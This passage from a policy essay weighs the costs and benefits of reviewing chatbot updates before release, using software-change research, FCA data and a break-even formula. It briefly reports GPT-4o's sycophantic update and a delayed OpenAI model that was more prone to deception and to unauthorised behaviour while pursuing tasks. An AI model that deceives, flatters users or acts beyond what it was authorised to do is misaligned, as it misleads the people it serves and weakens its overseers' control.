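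Review before release would delay improvements that benefit users. The Future Society found that updated models were on average 10.2 per cent more accurate on graduate-level questions than at their first release, and 32.3 per cent more accurate on mathematical reasoning. A four-week review would delay gains like these, which would be inconvenient but seldom seriously harmful. Delaying a safety or security fix can be much worse. Exempting such fixes could prevent a lot of harm and would hardly reduce the number of reviews, because only 4.8 per cent of the updates, or about one a year for each developer, focused on safety or security.

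### What studies of software approval found

Many organisations require someone outside the team that wrote a change, often a committee called a change advisory board, to approve it before release. DORA, a research programme on how organisations build and release software, found no evidence that this makes failures rarer. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* says that formal outside approval slows delivery, so teams release less often and in larger batches, which are riskier. Adding approvals in response to failures can therefore make the problem worse. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers.

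The research behind this is a survey, published in DORA's *Accelerate* (2019). Respondents rated statements such as "Production changes must be approved by an external body" (DORA, *Survey Questions*). The researchers also sorted teams into four groups by how often they released changes, how quickly a finished change reached users, how often changes failed and how quickly the team recovered. *State Of Dev Ops Report* gives a failure rate below 15 per cent for the best group and 46 to 60 per cent for the worst.

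A survey like this cannot show that approval boards cause poor performance, because companies with unreliable software may set up boards in response. DORA also counts speed as part of performance, so a slow process lowers a team's score even if it makes releases safer. The finding about failure rates doesn't depend on speed, but it concerns failures that engineers recognise, such as outages. The April 2025 GPT-4o update installed correctly and ran smoothly, so a survey respondent might have counted it as a success until the complaints began.

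DORA's explanation for the boards' poor record is that people far from a change may not understand its implications. This is a good argument against making a committee or regulator approve every chatbot update. It is a weaker argument against making the company test updates, since DORA recommends automated tests, review by a colleague, and extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. xAI could have adopted all of these for Grok's prompt without waiting for a board's approval.

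Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had better data than a survey because it analysed more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. Its results were more favourable to formal procedures. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) reports that firms whose governance arrangements were over a year old had proportionally fewer incidents caused by changes, and that firms that released changes more often had higher success rates. These are also correlations, and firms with modern systems may find both good governance and frequent releases easier.

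The FCA was less impressed by approval boards. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that they approved more than 90 per cent of the major changes they reviewed, and that some had not rejected any. An effective board could also have a high approval rate. Out-Law's *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers* reports that 3.8 per cent of major changes led to an incident, and at that rate even a board that foresaw every incident would approve about 96 per cent. A board that never rejects anything is harder to defend, unless engineers withdraw doubtful changes before it meets.

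Forrester's *The New Change Management*, which draws on a separate survey, found that effective change management was associated with more reliable services, but that sending every change to a board was not.

### The temptation to bundle

If a review costs the same however many changes it covers, the cheapest option is to bundle changes into one release. Suppose a company bundles ten changes, each with a 2 per cent chance of doing harm. The release has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one harmful change. If something goes wrong, staff have to consider all ten changes, plus 45 pairs that might do harm only in combination. Had the company released the changes one at a time, it would know which one to withdraw.

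Withdrawing the bundle would also deprive users of the nine good changes. OpenAI faced this problem when deciding how far to roll back GPT-4o.

Bundling changes has some advantages. Users adjust to one new version instead of ten, and testers can look for interactions in the finished product. But a company should bundle for those reasons, not to reduce paperwork. If small changes can pass a quick automated check on the day they are ready, holding them for a larger release saves little paperwork.

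### When a review pays for itself

A simple rule compares the harm that a review can be expected to prevent with what the review costs:

p × c × H > D + R

A review is worth doing if pcH > D + R, where p is the chance that a change is harmful, c is the chance that the review catches a harmful change, and H is the harm avoided by catching it. D is the cost of the delay, and R is the cost of the review itself.

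The figures in this example are invented. A harmful update does $20 million of damage in the week before the company notices and withdraws it. A full assessment costs $100,000 in staff time and catches 60 per cent of harmful updates. It also takes a week, and delaying an ordinary improvement that long costs $200,000. An automated test is much cheaper but catches only 40 per cent of harmful updates.

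| Change and type of review | Chance of harm | Expected harm avoided | Delay plus review | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New persona, full assessment | 5% | $600,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
| Small prompt edit, full assessment | 0.2% | $24,000 | $300,000 | No |
| Small prompt edit, automated test | 0.2% | $16,000 | $3,000 | Yes |
| Urgent fix for a fault already doing $20 million of damage a week, full assessment | 5% | $600,000 | $20.1 million | No |

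On these numbers, a full assessment of an ordinary change is worth its cost when the chance of harm is above 2.5 per cent. The FCA's figures fall on either side of that threshold, at 1.6 per cent for all changes and 3.8 per cent for major ones. They mostly describe problems with banks' computer systems, so they are weak evidence of how often a new persona does harm, but they suggest that realistic rates could be above or below the threshold.

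The chance that a review catches a harm matters as much as the size of the harm. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, so its chance of catching that fault depended almost entirely on whether executives listened to the testers who felt uneasy. If the chance is close to zero, a review has costs and almost no benefit, however dangerous the update.

The rule leaves out false alarms. The personality plan would wrongly fail about 20 per cent of harmless updates. If each false alarm meant another week's delay and another assessment, this would add about $57,000 to the expected cost of reviewing the new persona. The review would still be worth more than it cost, but by a smaller margin. The rule also leaves out the possibility that staff take more care when they know someone will check their work, which would make reviews more valuable than the rule implies.

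A more serious omission is who bears the costs. The company pays for the delay and the review, while users suffer most of the harm. If cancelled subscriptions and lawsuits would cost the company only $4 million of the $20 million, reviewing the new persona would save it an expected $120,000. It would therefore skip a $300,000 review worth $600,000 to everyone combined. This is the main economic reason to impose a legal duty instead of relying on companies' desire to avoid embarrassment.

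Some harms are also hard to price. Nobody knows the cost of a chatbot making a million people slightly less willing to apologise, so a company that wants to avoid a review can enter a low number. The chance of harm is also a guess, at least until the company has logged its changes and their consequences for long enough to calculate a rate.

### OpenAI's release gates

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a costly delay to a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, which made it more useful but also raised the risk of unauthorised behaviour. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that it was more prone to deception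 than earlier models.

Gangwar reports that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help, so users lost something. But OpenAI planned to reuse the base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If Astra counts as the replacement, users waited about two to seven weeks.

OpenAI's own loss may have been larger. The news came out the day before its annual developer conference, and Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He argues that private companies should not make such decisions alone, because rivals can exploit a careful company's delay. For the break-even rule, though, a customer who switches to an equally good model loses little, even though OpenAI loses revenue. Requiring reviews from every major developer would remove part of this competitive disadvantage, since rivals would have to wait too, but it would not help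 against developers outside the law's reach.

In November OpenAI described a system of safety checks in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before the model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. Outside parties also test the most capable models. OpenAI acknowledged that demanding stronger evidence slows releases, but said it gives the company more confidence to proceed.

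The company evidently thinks this trade is worthwhile for its most powerful models. But the gates apply when a model moves from one stage to the next, and editing the system prompt of a model already in public use doesn't move it. The review that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra also checked for different dangers from those of a flattering persona.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases, which are comprehensive arguments backed by evidence, as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. A safety case would be absurd for a change in a chatbot's tone, but a company that favours written justification during training can hardly object to writing a few pages before it releases a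 new persona.

### What unannounced changes cost businesses

Releasing changes without review or notice also causes problems, many of them for businesses that build products on someone else's model. Their software may need replies in an exact format, such as JSON, a standard way of laying out data. If the model starts adding a friendly sentence before the data, the software may stop working, even though a person reading the reply would hardly care.

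In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) ran 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models, three to five times each. Code for databases and logins was mostly reliable across models, but results on tasks that required JSON varied more. One model answered in JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. A business that looked only at an overall score could miss these failures.

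Most of those differences were between models with different names, so they show what can go wrong in an upgrade but not how often companies change models silently. One failure may have come from a silent change. Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the next day its code failed a test for safe encoding. The researchers suspected a change in Anthropic's infrastructure, but ordinary randomness could also explain a single failure. They also used the web interface, which doesn't identify exact versions.

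Chishti and colleagues propose that businesses write down what they need from a model, test each requirement separately, and adopt an update only if it passes. For a coding assistant, they might require that 95 per cent of database code passes its tests and that every JSON reply has the correct format. The scheme works well if the business can stay on the old version while it tests. If the provider changes the model in place, the tests can only show what broke, and the business must rewrite its prompts or switch models.

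If 1,000 businesses each spend ten hours testing an unannounced update to find out what it changed, they spend 10,000 hours in total. A review by three people over two weeks would take the provider 240 hours, but it would not replace all of the customers' testing, because the provider doesn't know what format each customer needs. A dated notice and a fixed snapshot of the model would save these businesses more time than an assessment would.

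Many businesses are poorly prepared for changes by their suppliers. Out-Law reports that most firms in the FCA's sample did not track third-party changes. Third parties caused 18 per cent of the technology failures that firms reported to the FCA in 2019, and changes they had made caused 22 per cent of those, or only about 4 per cent of all reported failures. But the data predate the spread of chatbots, whose behaviour a supplier can alter with one sentence.

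### Letting urgent fixes through

An assessment rule needs an emergency exemption, as the last row of the table shows. OpenAI's Sunday-night edit to GPT-4o's prompt reduced a harm that was already reaching users, and delaying it a week would have been indefensible.

The exemption could apply when a company has evidence of current harm and makes a change limited to reducing it. A second person would approve the fix, the company would record it in the log, and automated tests would run during the release. The full review would follow within a deadline, perhaps the five working days that American carmakers have to file a recall notice. If the company missed the deadline, blocking its non-urgent changes until it finished the review would be a better penalty than forcing it to withdraw the fix, which would bring the harm back.

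The FCA's data are somewhat reassuring about skipping the usual checks. Emergency changes caused incidents 1.5 per cent of the time, slightly less often than changes in general, which the regulator thought might be because firms are more alert to risk in an emergency. Simmons & Simmons give another possible reason, that an incident is often already open when staff make an emergency change. Staff may then have attributed any new problems to the existing incident, in which case the true rate is higher. Participants in the FCA's workshops still wanted subject experts to review emergency changes.

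Repairs and protective updates can also do great damage. The Future Society cites an update by the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers. So even an urgent fix should go to a small share of users first, unless waiting an hour or two to release it to everyone would do too much harm.

A company in a hurry might call every change an emergency. Regulators could discourage this by requiring it to report how often it uses the exemption. The changelogs listed about one safety-focused update per developer per year, so even allowing for fixes that changelogs omit, a company that claimed 50 emergencies in a year would need to justify them. DORA suggests making the normal process fast enough for emergencies too. That is sensible for automated tests that take an hour, but experts cannot read long conversations that quickly.

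### Cheaper checks for ordinary changes

Automated tests are the least expensive way to reduce delay, since a company can run them on every edit without asking anyone to judge its importance. Most of the expense is in writing good tests, which the company can reuse. But the tests find only what the people who wrote them thought to measure. A company would need to add a test whenever users discover a new kind of fault, or updates like the one to GPT-4o would keep passing.

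A staged rollout, which is similar to Anthropic's cautious soak periods, limits how many people a bad update reaches, but it also delays improvements. If 1 per cent of users get an update immediately, 10 per cent have it after a week and everyone has it after two, the average user waits nearly two weeks. A company that already releases updates this way cannot easily claim that one more week for an assessment would be intolerable. It could also run part of the assessment during the first stage, but some users would then get the update before the assessment was complete.

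Reserving full review for large changes would reduce the number of reviews most. Size did predict incidents to some extent in the FCA's data, where major changes made up roughly 7 or 8 per cent of the total and caused about 19 per cent of the incidents. But a size threshold would have exempted from full review the changes that caused the other four-fifths. Such a threshold would probably work even less well for chatbots, because the edits to Grok's prompt were only a few lines long.

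A threshold also gives companies a reason to split a large change into pieces that each fall below it. The FDA's practice of comparing each version with the last one it cleared would catch this.
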